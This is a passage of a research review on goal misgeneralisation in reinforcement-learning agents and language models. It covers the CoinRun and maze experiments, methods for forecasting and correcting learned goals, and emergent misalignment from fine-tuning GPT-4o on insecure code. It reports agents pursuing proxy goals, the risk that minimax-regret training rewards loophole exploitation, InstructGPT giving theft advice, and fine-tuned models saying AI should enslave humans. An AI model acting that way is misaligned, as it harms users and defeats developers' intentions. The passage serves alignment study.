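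In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralisation for any learning system. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with another goal instead of the intended one. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally. Shah and colleagues describe their account of capability as provisional.

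The definitions differ on systems that could not have achieved the intended goal anyway. Suppose the desk-scrubbing robot from earlier enters a canteen where the mud has dried so hard that a small amount of retraining would not enable the robot to remove it. The robot goes to the tables and polishes the floor underneath. This is goal misgeneralisation under Langosco's definition, because the robot is goal-directed and earns little reward. Shah's definition excludes it, because the robot is not capable of the intended task.

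### What the game-playing agents learned instead

In another version of the CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of the 100,000 levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. The other levels varied widely in layout and enemies, but this variety did not help because the coin was always at the end of the level.

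An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers also estimated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Even agents that had never seen a randomly placed coin missed it less often than they would have missed an invisible one, which suggests that the coin influenced them slightly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so they found no such influence. In their version, varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

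Varying the training environment helped less in a maze experiment by Langosco's team. They trained an agent to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around that corner, and enlarged the region step by step. The agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then an unreliable guide.

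In another maze task, the reward came from reaching a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so position could not serve as a proxy. The new mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding mazes where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). This shows that it relied on colour more than shape. Nothing in training made colour the wrong choice, so going to the gem is an error only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

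In the keys-and-chests experiment, the proxy, collecting keys, was a means to the intended goal of opening chests. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the bottleneck. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

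### Different proxies in the actor and the critic

The algorithm in these experiments trains a network with two outputs. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the future return from the current screen. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor, so one might expect an agent with a mistaken critic to pursue whatever the critic assigns a high value.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent's actor pursues what its critic values in CoinRun. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then built levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. The actor continued to the right every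 time it reached the wall (n = 114), whereas an actor that pursued what the critic valued would have stopped there or come back.

The critic had therefore learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. During training the episode ended at the coin, so the actor never had to learn where to stop. Langosco's team conclude that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values. The difference between critic and actor also matters for predicting behaviour from an agent's internals, since an engineer who read the critic's estimates in CoinRun would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

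### Examples beyond the designed video games

Langosco's team set up their games to produce the failure, but Shah and colleagues found one of their examples in MEDAL-ADR, an agent other researchers had built to learn from companions. The agent must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start, and it is rewarded for correct visits and penalised for incorrect ones. In training, an expert bot sometimes visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the bot and remember the order after the bot left.

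Shah's team replaced the expert with a bot that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed the bot, kept collecting penalties, and scored far below a random policy. Its observations included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem. When the team instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map. This second failure is capability misgeneralisation, and it does less damage because an agent that does nothing coherent in this environment scores around zero.

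The agent's own success can also create the unfamiliar situation. In a grid world with monsters, apples earned a reward, monsters caused a penalty, and shields let the agent destroy monsters. Shah's team trained one agent on 25-step episodes and tested it on 200-step episodes. Monsters were nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so collecting shields nearly always made sense. In the longer episodes, the agent destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields, and it picked up fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Its behaviour fell between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters", and training on 100-step episodes corrected it.

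Their tree-chopping example has no separate test phase. The agent learns continuously on a 10 × 10 grid and earns a reward for each tree it cuts down. With $n$ trees standing out of a maximum of 10, the chance that a new one appears is

$$r = \max\left(10^{-6},\ 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

The chance of regrowth is about 29% with nine trees, 9% with one tree and one in a million with none. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster was always an improvement. Once it became competent, it usually cleared the whole grid and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave trees standing. In another version, where the minimum chance of regrowth was zero, the agent cut down every tree and never recovered. Continued training can therefore correct a wrong goal only if the agent can still learn after its mistakes.

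The Gopher example involves no reinforcement learning. Shah's team gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten example dialogues. In each dialogue, the computer asks for the values of exactly two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Given new expressions with one or three unknowns, Gopher asked for the right number of values. When an expression had no unknowns, it asked redundant questions, such as what 6 was before adding 6 and 2, although the prompt said to give the answer once all the variables were known. Shah's team describe Gopher's goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

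Shah's team are less sure how to classify a failure by InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If the people who rated answers would have preferred a refusal, this would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred the advice, in which case the reward was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers had been noisy, and Shah's team leave the question open. To classify a failure this way, an investigator has to know how the behaviour would have been rewarded in training, even if it never occurred there.

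### Why training settles on a proxy

Langosco and colleagues identify two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, because otherwise the agent memorises sequences of moves and acts incompetently in a new environment. Second, the training environment must contain a proxy that tracks the intended goal during training but not in the new environment. They consider both conditions easy to meet, since most real tasks need varied training and complex environments contain many proxies.

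Shah and colleagues show how little a few correct examples can rule out. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices by searching for weights in the score

$$\theta_{\text{cost}} \times \text{cost} + \theta_{\text{stops}} \times \text{stops} + \theta_{\text{night}} \times \text{night}$$

Alice's true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights, so she dislikes all three. In both training examples she takes a non-stop night flight because every alternative has a stop. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain these choices equally well. Suppose the assistant learns those weights and must then choose between a non-stop day flight with a cost of 5 and a non-stop night flight with a cost of 9. The flights score −5 and −12 by Alice's true weights, but 5 and 11 by the learned ones. The assistant applies its learned weights correctly and books the night flight, which she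 likes less.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a lemma that generalises this argument. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training, but in some other environment, optimal behaviour for one is very bad by the standard of the other. If all we know about a training method is that it produces a capable agent that does well in training, the agent may misgeneralise. The lemma establishes that such an agent is possible but does not show how likely training is to produce it.

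How likely an agent is to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favor some solutions over others that fit equally well, and on chance factors such as the network's initial weights. Langosco's team expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may use simpler features, or it may be denser, meaning that the agent makes progress on it more often. For example, picking up keys is denser than opening chests because the agent must find a key before it can open a chest. The team compare this with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. These explanations fit the experiments but remain untested, because the experiments did not vary simplicity and density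 separately.

A more capable system would not necessarily avoid the problem, even if it understood what its developers wanted. Ngo and colleagues argue that the optimisation algorithm, rather than the system itself, selects the system's goals. It selects goals that give a low training loss and suit the inductive biases, and a misaligned goal can do both.

More varied training worked in CoinRun and the monster game, where the experimenters knew which feature to vary. But Shah and colleagues point out that many features stay fixed throughout any training. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange meetings with friends for a user, Alice, before the COVID-19 pandemic, when the meetings were always in restaurants. During the pandemic it keeps booking restaurants, even though it knows that she prefers video calls. Few developers in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic in the training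 data.

Another option is to keep every solution that fits the training data and ask a person when the solutions' outputs differ, much as the lava robot could ask its designer. Shah's team note that requiring unanimous agreement may be too cautious, while averaging over the solutions makes the result depend heavily on the prior.

### Whether the agents learned a goal

Describing this behaviour in terms of goals is open to challenge. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, argued that nobody could show conclusively which goal a system had learned, if any, because researchers could observe only its behaviour. In an interview that Hadshar quotes, Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of Shah's paper, similarly called the examples "more like behavioral goal misgeneralization" and said that a system might just be following the wrong heuristic. In CoinRun, a rule such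 as "press right, and jump if something is in the way" would look just like a goal of reaching the end. Gopher's redundant questions could come from copying the pattern of the ten dialogues.

Hadshar also argues that a wrong goal is often hard to distinguish from a lack of capability. One image classifier learned to associate malignant skin lesions with the rulers doctors placed beside them. We can say that it competently pursued the goal of detecting rulers, or that it was bad at detecting tumours. The tree-chopping agent's failure is similarly ambiguous. It had little experience of a nearly bare grid, so it may have had the right aim without knowing that new trees would stop appearing. Under Shah's definition, the agent was capable of chopping sustainably if a little tuning would have made it do so, which depends on how much tuning counts as a little.

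The permeable wall experiment partly answers these doubts. "Move right" and "move to the wall" predicted the same behaviour in ordinary levels, so Langosco's team built levels in which the predictions differed. The result ruled out "move to the wall" as a description of the actor, but it did not show whether the actor was aiming to move right or just following a rule that made it do so. The agent-and-device comparison addresses that question, but its answer depends on which rules count as devices. The rules in the grid experiment took only the square ahead as input, and a richer set might have explained the same movements better.

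Researchers have since looked inside one of the maze networks, which weakens the claim that only behaviour can be observed. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that Langosco's team had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 area. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separated at some point, called the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of these mazes, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner. Three distances, including that from the corner to the cheese, predicted with 82% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps. This suggests that the agent was reacting to nearby cheese rather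 than weighing up the two routes, which would give it no obvious reason to use straight-line distance.

Mini and colleagues found that, about halfway through the network, the activity of 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced this activity with a recording from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising one of the 32,768 activations at that layer often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. The network therefore represents where the cheese is and uses that information to choose its moves, which behaviour alone could not show. But moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than editing the channels, so other parts of the network must track its position too.

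Reading a simple policy can also reveal that the agent had no goal of the expected kind. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy in the form of a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that end in an action. The policy consistently solved a task in which the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place, so it seemed to be seeking the goal. The tree showed that it followed the wall and avoided stepping into lava but had not learned to go around the lava. Nobody can read a large network this way, so a similar shortcut could go unnoticed in a network that appears to pursue a goal.

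Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that better measurements would settle which goal an agent has. They ask whether a mouse that runs to the cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Each description can be made more detailed without limit, and a classifier trained on a network's internal activity still depends on someone deciding what counts as a goal. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reflects how well a formal model fits a system, rather than an objective fact about the system. The same problem arises with the yellow gem, where "reach yellow things" and "reach yellow things in mazes" fit the evidence equally well.

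Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, agree that there is no established method for attributing goals, but combine behavioural tests with measurements of internal activity. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, text maps of grids and asked it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

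This resembles the behaviour of the keys-and-chests agent, but the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs without a door. The key distracted the model, and the result doesn't meet either definition of goal misgeneralisation. Arghal and colleagues also recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity and found that the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Such a map can help distinguish a wrong goal from a mistaken belief about where the goal is.

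Whether an agent has a wrong goal or only a habit matters for predicting what it will do. If the CoinRun agent were aiming for the end of the level, it should find another route when the way to the right is blocked, whereas an agent that simply pressed right would get stuck. One argument that the dispute does not matter in practice is that a capable system that behaves as though it had the wrong goal is functionally misaligned, whatever it represents internally, a view Hadshar reports. The agent that followed the bad guide supports this argument, since it collected the same penalties whether following was its goal or its habit.

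The 2022 papers do not show how common the failure is, because researchers designed most of the examples to produce it. Hadshar found no case in a deployed system by 2023 and no real-world harm. The definitions also do not predict which goal a training run will produce. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether agents' training history predicts what they do in unfamiliar environments, using agents trained to pursue one object or two objects in succession.

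## Predicting and changing the goal an agent will learn

Langosco and colleagues designed their CoinRun levels to produce a particular wrong goal, but their maze agent's preference for the yellow gem over the red line would have been harder to predict. If such preferences follow consistently from the network and its training, someone could learn to predict them. But they might depend on chance, in which case two runs of the same procedure could produce agents with different goals.

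Mini and colleagues could predict fairly well when one maze agent would reach the cheese, but only after observing that agent in thousands of unfamiliar mazes. A developer needs to make such predictions before training, from the training plan alone. The 2026 study of goal generalisation in sequential reinforcement learning attempted this.

### Preferences among coloured shapes

Each agent in the study learned to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in 8 × 8 mazes. The training objects came in three colours and four shapes. Some agents trained on one object, while others trained on one and then a second. Some mazes also contained a distractor object. The main analysis covers 108 agents, and the full data set covers 298.

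The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded how often it reached each one, or neither. They added a colour and two shapes that no agent had seen in training, which brought the total to 24 objects, and tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs.

An agent's choices could be circular, so that it chooses a cross over a ring, the ring over a plus and the plus over the cross. To check for this, the researchers gave each object an Elo score, a chess-style rating that predicts choices in the same way as a reward model's Bradley–Terry scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, the agent more often reached the object with the higher score. This means that 24 numbers summarise most of an agent's choices, though it doesn't show that the agents represented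 goals internally.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. Diamonds were an exception, since an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and cared only a little about diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of any colour or shape. The researchers link the general pattern to convolutional networks, a standard type for processing images, because earlier work found that they classify objects more by shape than by colour. But the agent that went for the yellow gem also had a convolutional network, so the type of network alone can't fully explain which feature an agent prefers.

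Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses, but it kept strong preferences for diamonds and for blue objects. When the two training objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent that learned to seek a red object of another shape before training on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of the stages could therefore change an agent's preferences, but the researchers saw no strong order effects when the two objects shared no features.

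### Latent policy gradients

To predict these preferences, the researchers built a small model of training that they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the networks' 4.8 million parameters with a vector $w$ of ten latent variables, as many as there are colours and shapes, and simulates how training would change $w$. These variables are part of the forecaster's model, not the agent.

An object's features form a vector $\phi$, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else. Its value to the agent is

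$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

The saliency matrix $S$ controls how quickly training changes the value of each feature. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability $\Pi = e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$, where the 1 in the denominator stands for reaching nothing.

Training moves $w$ in the direction that most increases

$$J = \Pi + \tau\, h(\Pi)$$

The first term is the chance of reaching the rewarded object. The second is the entropy $h(\Pi) = -\Pi\log\Pi - (1-\Pi)\log(1-\Pi)$, which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. It stops the value from growing forever. By the chain rule, the gradient has three factors: $\partial J/\partial \Pi = 1 - \tau v$, $\partial \Pi/\partial v = \Pi(1-\Pi)$ and $\partial v/\partial w = S^{\top}\phi$. Multiplying them gives

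$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau v)\,\Pi(1-\Pi)\,S^{\top}\phi$$

Only the last factor has a direction, and it stays the same throughout a training stage. The weights therefore move in a straight line until $v = 1/\tau$, where the first factor becomes zero. All the weight vectors that give the object this value form a hyperplane, a flat surface in the space of weights, and training projects the starting weights $w_0$ onto it:

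$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi\cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi$$

Each stage makes the smallest change to the weights that gives the current goal its target value. Training therefore doesn't lower a value left over from an earlier stage unless the new goal affects the same features. The formula is exact only when training runs to convergence without a distractor. A distractor adds a component to the gradient that depends on the distractor's features.

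Suppose $S$ is diagonal, with entries of 2 for every shape and 1 for every colour. The target value is 2 and the weights start at zero. For a red cross, $S^{\top}\phi$ has a 2 for "cross" and a 1 for "red", so its squared length is 5. Training produces weights of 0.8 for "cross" and 0.4 for "red". Multiplying by $S$ again gives a value of 1.6 for being a cross and 0.4 for being red. Because saliency enters twice, a shape that is twice as salient as a colour gets four times the value.

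The agent now enters a maze with a blue cross (value 1.6) and a red ring (value 0.4). If it reaches one of them, the probability that it reaches the cross is $1/(1+e^{-1.2})$, or about 77%.

Suppose this agent then trains on a red ring. The ring already has a value of 0.4 because it is red, so training has to add only 1.6:

| Training | Value of "cross" | Value of "ring" | Value of "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
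| Red cross only | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Red ring only | 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.6 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.28 | 1.6 | 0.72 |

The value of crosses persists through the second stage, the value of red grows, and the agent learns less about rings than it would have from scratch. Reversing the order of the stages swaps the values of the two shapes. If the second object had been a blue ring, which shares neither color nor shape with a red cross, the order would not have mattered in this example.

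The fitted matrix also has off-diagonal entries, so training on one feature can change the value of another. For example, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, which no agent saw in training, and training on crosses lowers the value of rings.

### How well the forecasts work

The method has 57 adjustable parameters, which are the same for every agent. The researchers fitted them to three quarters of the training histories and predicted the preferences of agents with the remaining histories. They measured error as the KL divergence between the observed and predicted chances of reaching each object or neither. The average error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for a forecast that gives all three outcomes equal chances. Even scores fitted directly to each agent's observed choices leave an error of 0.092, because each object has one fixed score that must account for every choice. The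 method therefore achieves nearly four fifths of the improvement possible with fixed scores.

When the researchers fitted the method only to agents with one training stage, it predicted agents with two stages much better than assuming that every outcome was equally likely, with an error of 0.185 against 0.378. When they fitted the method to the full data set and tested it on the same data, it identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs that were not near-ties. This figure fell to 79.0% after they removed the outcome in which the agent reached neither object, so part of the method's success comes from predicting how often an agent will reach either object.

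A variant that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well, with an error of 0.155 on held-out histories, while one that used only the last stage did worse, at 0.207. So a forecaster needs to know everything the agent trained on, but knowing the order adds little on average. The researchers acknowledge that their model may not yet capture order effects properly.

They used one network architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent with a single random seed, which sets its initial weights and other chance elements of training. They argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for using a single seed. However, they did not measure how much two agents with the same history would differ, which requires running one procedure many times. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) simplified the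 maze with the ambiguous line and gem, which made it run 60 times faster, and trained 100 agents with different seeds. According to the paper, a procedure that produces capable agents with different goals is a considerable concern for advanced systems. Even a perfect forecast for such a procedure could give only the probability of each goal.

Using the method also requires knowing a good deal about the shift. Someone has to list the features that might matter, and the saliency matrix comes from watching other agents choose between objects with those features. The list contains colours and shapes but no positions, so the method could not have predicted that an agent would head for the corner of a maze. The researchers hope to extend it to the systems that motivated the work, such as language models, which are also trained in several stages.

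### How much variety training needs

Developers can also try to change the goal an agent learns, most simply by breaking the link between the goal and the proxy in some training environments. Langosco's team did this by moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured how many such environments an agent needs to learn the intended goal.

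They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall well short of the best return on the true goal. In the first of their three grid worlds, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner, so the distinguishing levels are mostly those where it is elsewhere. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish. The third is a version of the keys-and-chests game. They trained agents on a fixed mixture of levels and tested them on distinguishing ones.

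In the corner and keys-and-chests games, agents learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. Below these thresholds, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and pursued the proxy competently on distinguishing ones. Training for much longer helped slightly in the dish game. The share required therefore varies between tasks that look alike, and a developer who adds a few unusual cases can't assume they are enough.

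A theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows why a few distinguishing cases may not help. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing, and training stops once the average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most $\alpha$ on average, so if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training may stop at such a policy. Suppose this policy falls short by more than 0.5 on each distinguishing level. If these levels make up 1% of training, its average training loss is between 0.005 and 0.01. If they make up 90% of the levels it meets in use, its average loss there is more than 0.45. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but does not establish how likely it is.

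As in the earlier experiments, the developer has to know roughly what will change in order to vary it.

### Training on the levels with the highest regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose looking for distinguishing levels automatically. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the gap between the best possible return there and the return the policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

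A mouse that runs to an empty corner has high regret if the cheese was within reach. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose regret is lowest on the mixture that is worst for it:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\left[G(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

Here $\Lambda$ is any probability distribution over the available levels. Rare levels count as much as common ones, because the maximizing distribution can put all its weight on a single level.

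A second theorem states that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return under every distribution of those levels, including the one the agent encounters in deployment. If the policy can observe which level it is in, a single policy can act optimally in all of them, so the minimum is zero and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of it has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under any distribution. If the agent observes only part of the level, some regret may be unavoidable and the guarantee is weaker.

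Regret also avoids a problem with worst-case planning in inverse reward design, which needed an arbitrary reference point. Regret compares the agent's return with the best possible return in each level. Without that comparison, a search for the lowest return would select mazes in which the mouse cannot reach the cheese. Every policy does equally badly in those mazes, so the agent learns nothing from them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on the worst-case return, the agents did not become competent in any kind of level.

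In practice, a program searches for high-regret levels during training. The simpler of the two methods tested keeps a store of 4,096 levels. At some steps, the program samples new levels from the training mixture, estimates the agent's regret on each and stores those with the highest estimates. At other steps, it trains the agent on stored levels and updates the estimates. The second method, ACCEL, also makes twelve small random changes, such as adding or removing a wall, to levels it has just used, and stores the altered levels if the agent's regret on them is high.

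Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return. One version uses the highest return the agent has achieved in the level. The other computes the best possible return exactly with a path-finding algorithm, which is feasible in a small grid but not in most real tasks.

Both methods generally increased the share of distinguishing levels that the agent trained on. In the corner game, they produced the intended goal when only 1% of the levels in the original mixture were distinguishing, while ordinary training required 10%. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three games even when the share was 1 in 100,000. Some agents still failed when the cheese was in particular squares, and training took about twice as long.

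In the keys-and-chests game, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels in this game have few chests, so the agent rarely got a high return on them by chance. Its highest return so far was therefore well below the best possible, which made the estimated regret too low, and the program passed over the levels the agent most needed.

Minimax-regret training does not require the developer to know the proxy or which levels are distinguishing. But it can only find levels that its generator or edits can produce. When the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only in a version whose edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. The designer of those edits had to decide what could vary, but did not have to know which variation would matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the levels could also come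 from a learned world model. If no accessible level is distinguishing, they suggest other approaches, such as an agent that detects unfamiliar situations and asks an expert.

The guarantee also depends on the reward being right in the unusual levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that written rewards may be wrong there. If the written reward has a loophole in one level, a policy that does what the designer intended has high regret in that level, as measured by the written reward. The program will therefore choose that level and train the agent to use the loophole. The method suits goal misgeneralisation under a correct reward, but it could make reward hacking worse.

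Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that minimax-regret training could improve as agents become more capable, because more capable systems should be better at finding or constructing high-regret levels. Their experiments support this only indirectly, since they varied the search method and the regret estimate in small grids.

### Asking a language model what is ambiguous

A developer who hasn't noticed a proxy could ask a language model to look for one. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried this on Langosco's maze, with the cheese in a region of varying size around the upper right corner. They paused training two thirds of the way through, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task and examples of the agent's routes, and asked how the agent might fail in other settings. In 80% of queries, the model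 pointed out that the agent could not tell the cheese from its location.

Nait El Barj and Sautory assumed that the developer could observe the agent in mazes with the cheese elsewhere but had no reward function for those mazes and could not change the training environment. This ruled out the obvious step of training the agent there. They recorded 158 of the agent's attempts in mazes with randomly placed cheese and had GPT-4 choose between attempts in about 1,800 pairs. GPT-4 tended to choose whichever attempt was shown second, so they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it as the reward for the last third of training, in the original mazes.

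The resulting agents found randomly placed cheese more often than ordinary agents at seven of the ten region sizes, and about as often at the other three. The largest gain came at region size 4. According to Nait El Barj and Sautory, the reward model penalised agents for going to the corner when the cheese was somewhere else. At region size 1, the cheese was always in the corner during training, so agents were never penalised this way and the method had no effect. The method therefore needs some variety in the original mazes. With large regions, ordinary training already worked fairly well.

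GPT-4 correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese in 77% of cases, where guessing would give 50%, but it solved only 10% of mazes itself. Nait El Barj and Sautory take this as a sign that a language model can supervise an agent at a task it can't do. The 80% figure is weaker evidence that language models can discover unknown proxies. The prompt asked specifically about failures to generalise, and GPT-4 may have seen this one in training because Langosco's team had already published it. In the printed sample answer, GPT-4 listed eight possible problems, including changing walls and fake cheeses. Nait El Barj and Sautory followed up the one they knew to be real, but a developer who did not know which problem was real would have had to test all eight.

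Language can also help earlier, when a robot learns a reward function from demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (2025) describes a person moving a robot arm along a path and saying "Stay away". Many reward functions fit the path, and the instruction doesn't specify what to avoid, but the path and instruction together suggest that the robot should stay away from the laptop on the table. The method uses a language model to infer from both which features the reward should depend on. The person does not have to foresee a particular shift, but the words or the demonstration must be relevant to whatever changes later. If the laptop was always next to a cup, "stay away" and a path around both would not show which of them the robot should avoid when they are apart.

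## Language models in situations their training did not cover

The game-playing agents started from random weights and learned about coins, keys and corners only from the rewards in one game. A language model learns a great deal before it receives any rewards, because developers first pretrain it to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. Good predictions require some representation of the characters in that text, including careful doctors, con artists and film villains. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples or with rewards.

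Fine-tuning on a narrow task can strengthen a much broader pattern the model already has. Suppose the examples show an assistant recommending the wrong dose of a medicine. "Recommend wrong doses" and "be an assistant that harms people" fit these examples equally well, just as "go to the coin" and "go to the end" both fitted the CoinRun levels. But a short list of colours and shapes covered most of what the maze agents could learn to prefer, and nobody has a comparable list of what a language model could learn.

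### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, researchers found that training a model to write insecure code also changed its answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes that work and adds new experiments. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for a flaw, and the answers did not mention one. On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

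Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used GPT-4o to grade the answers for harm and discarded incoherent ones. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and illegal advice. The team calls this effect emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

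Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intention matters, because giving flawed code to an unsuspecting user seems malicious but supplying it for a class does not.

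The effect also occurs without code. Betley's team told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" while it continued sequences of numbers, which led it to favour numbers such as 666 and 911. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on the sequences, without that instruction. The copy gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, most often when the wording around a question resembled the number tasks.

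Misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code doesn't depend on the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Betley's team tested this because that training could sharpen the contrast between good and bad assistants. They fine-tuned a base model, which had only been through pretraining, and it also gave misaligned answers when the questions appeared inside a programming task. The team warn against reading much into the exact rates, because some answers, such as a line of code that displayed the words "join my cult", counted as both insecure code and misalignment.

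Some evidence from inside the models supports the idea that fine-tuning strengthens an existing character. Wang and colleagues (2025), whose work Betley and colleagues discuss, used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into interpretable features. They found that training on tasks such as writing insecure code strengthened a feature they labelled a "toxic persona", which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Other researchers reduced the misalignment by suppressing related patterns of activity.

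Emergent misalignment shares features with both reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation but does not fit neatly into either category. As in reward hacking, the training signal was at fault, because the examples were bad by ordinary standards and the model did what they showed on coding tasks. But no example rewarded praise for Nazis. Betley and colleagues distinguish the effect from goal misgeneralisation because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and not directed at a goal. A model that answers one question in five harmfully and the rest normally is not consistently pursuing anything. As in goal misgeneralisation, though, the training data fitted both a narrow lesson and a broad one.

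### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

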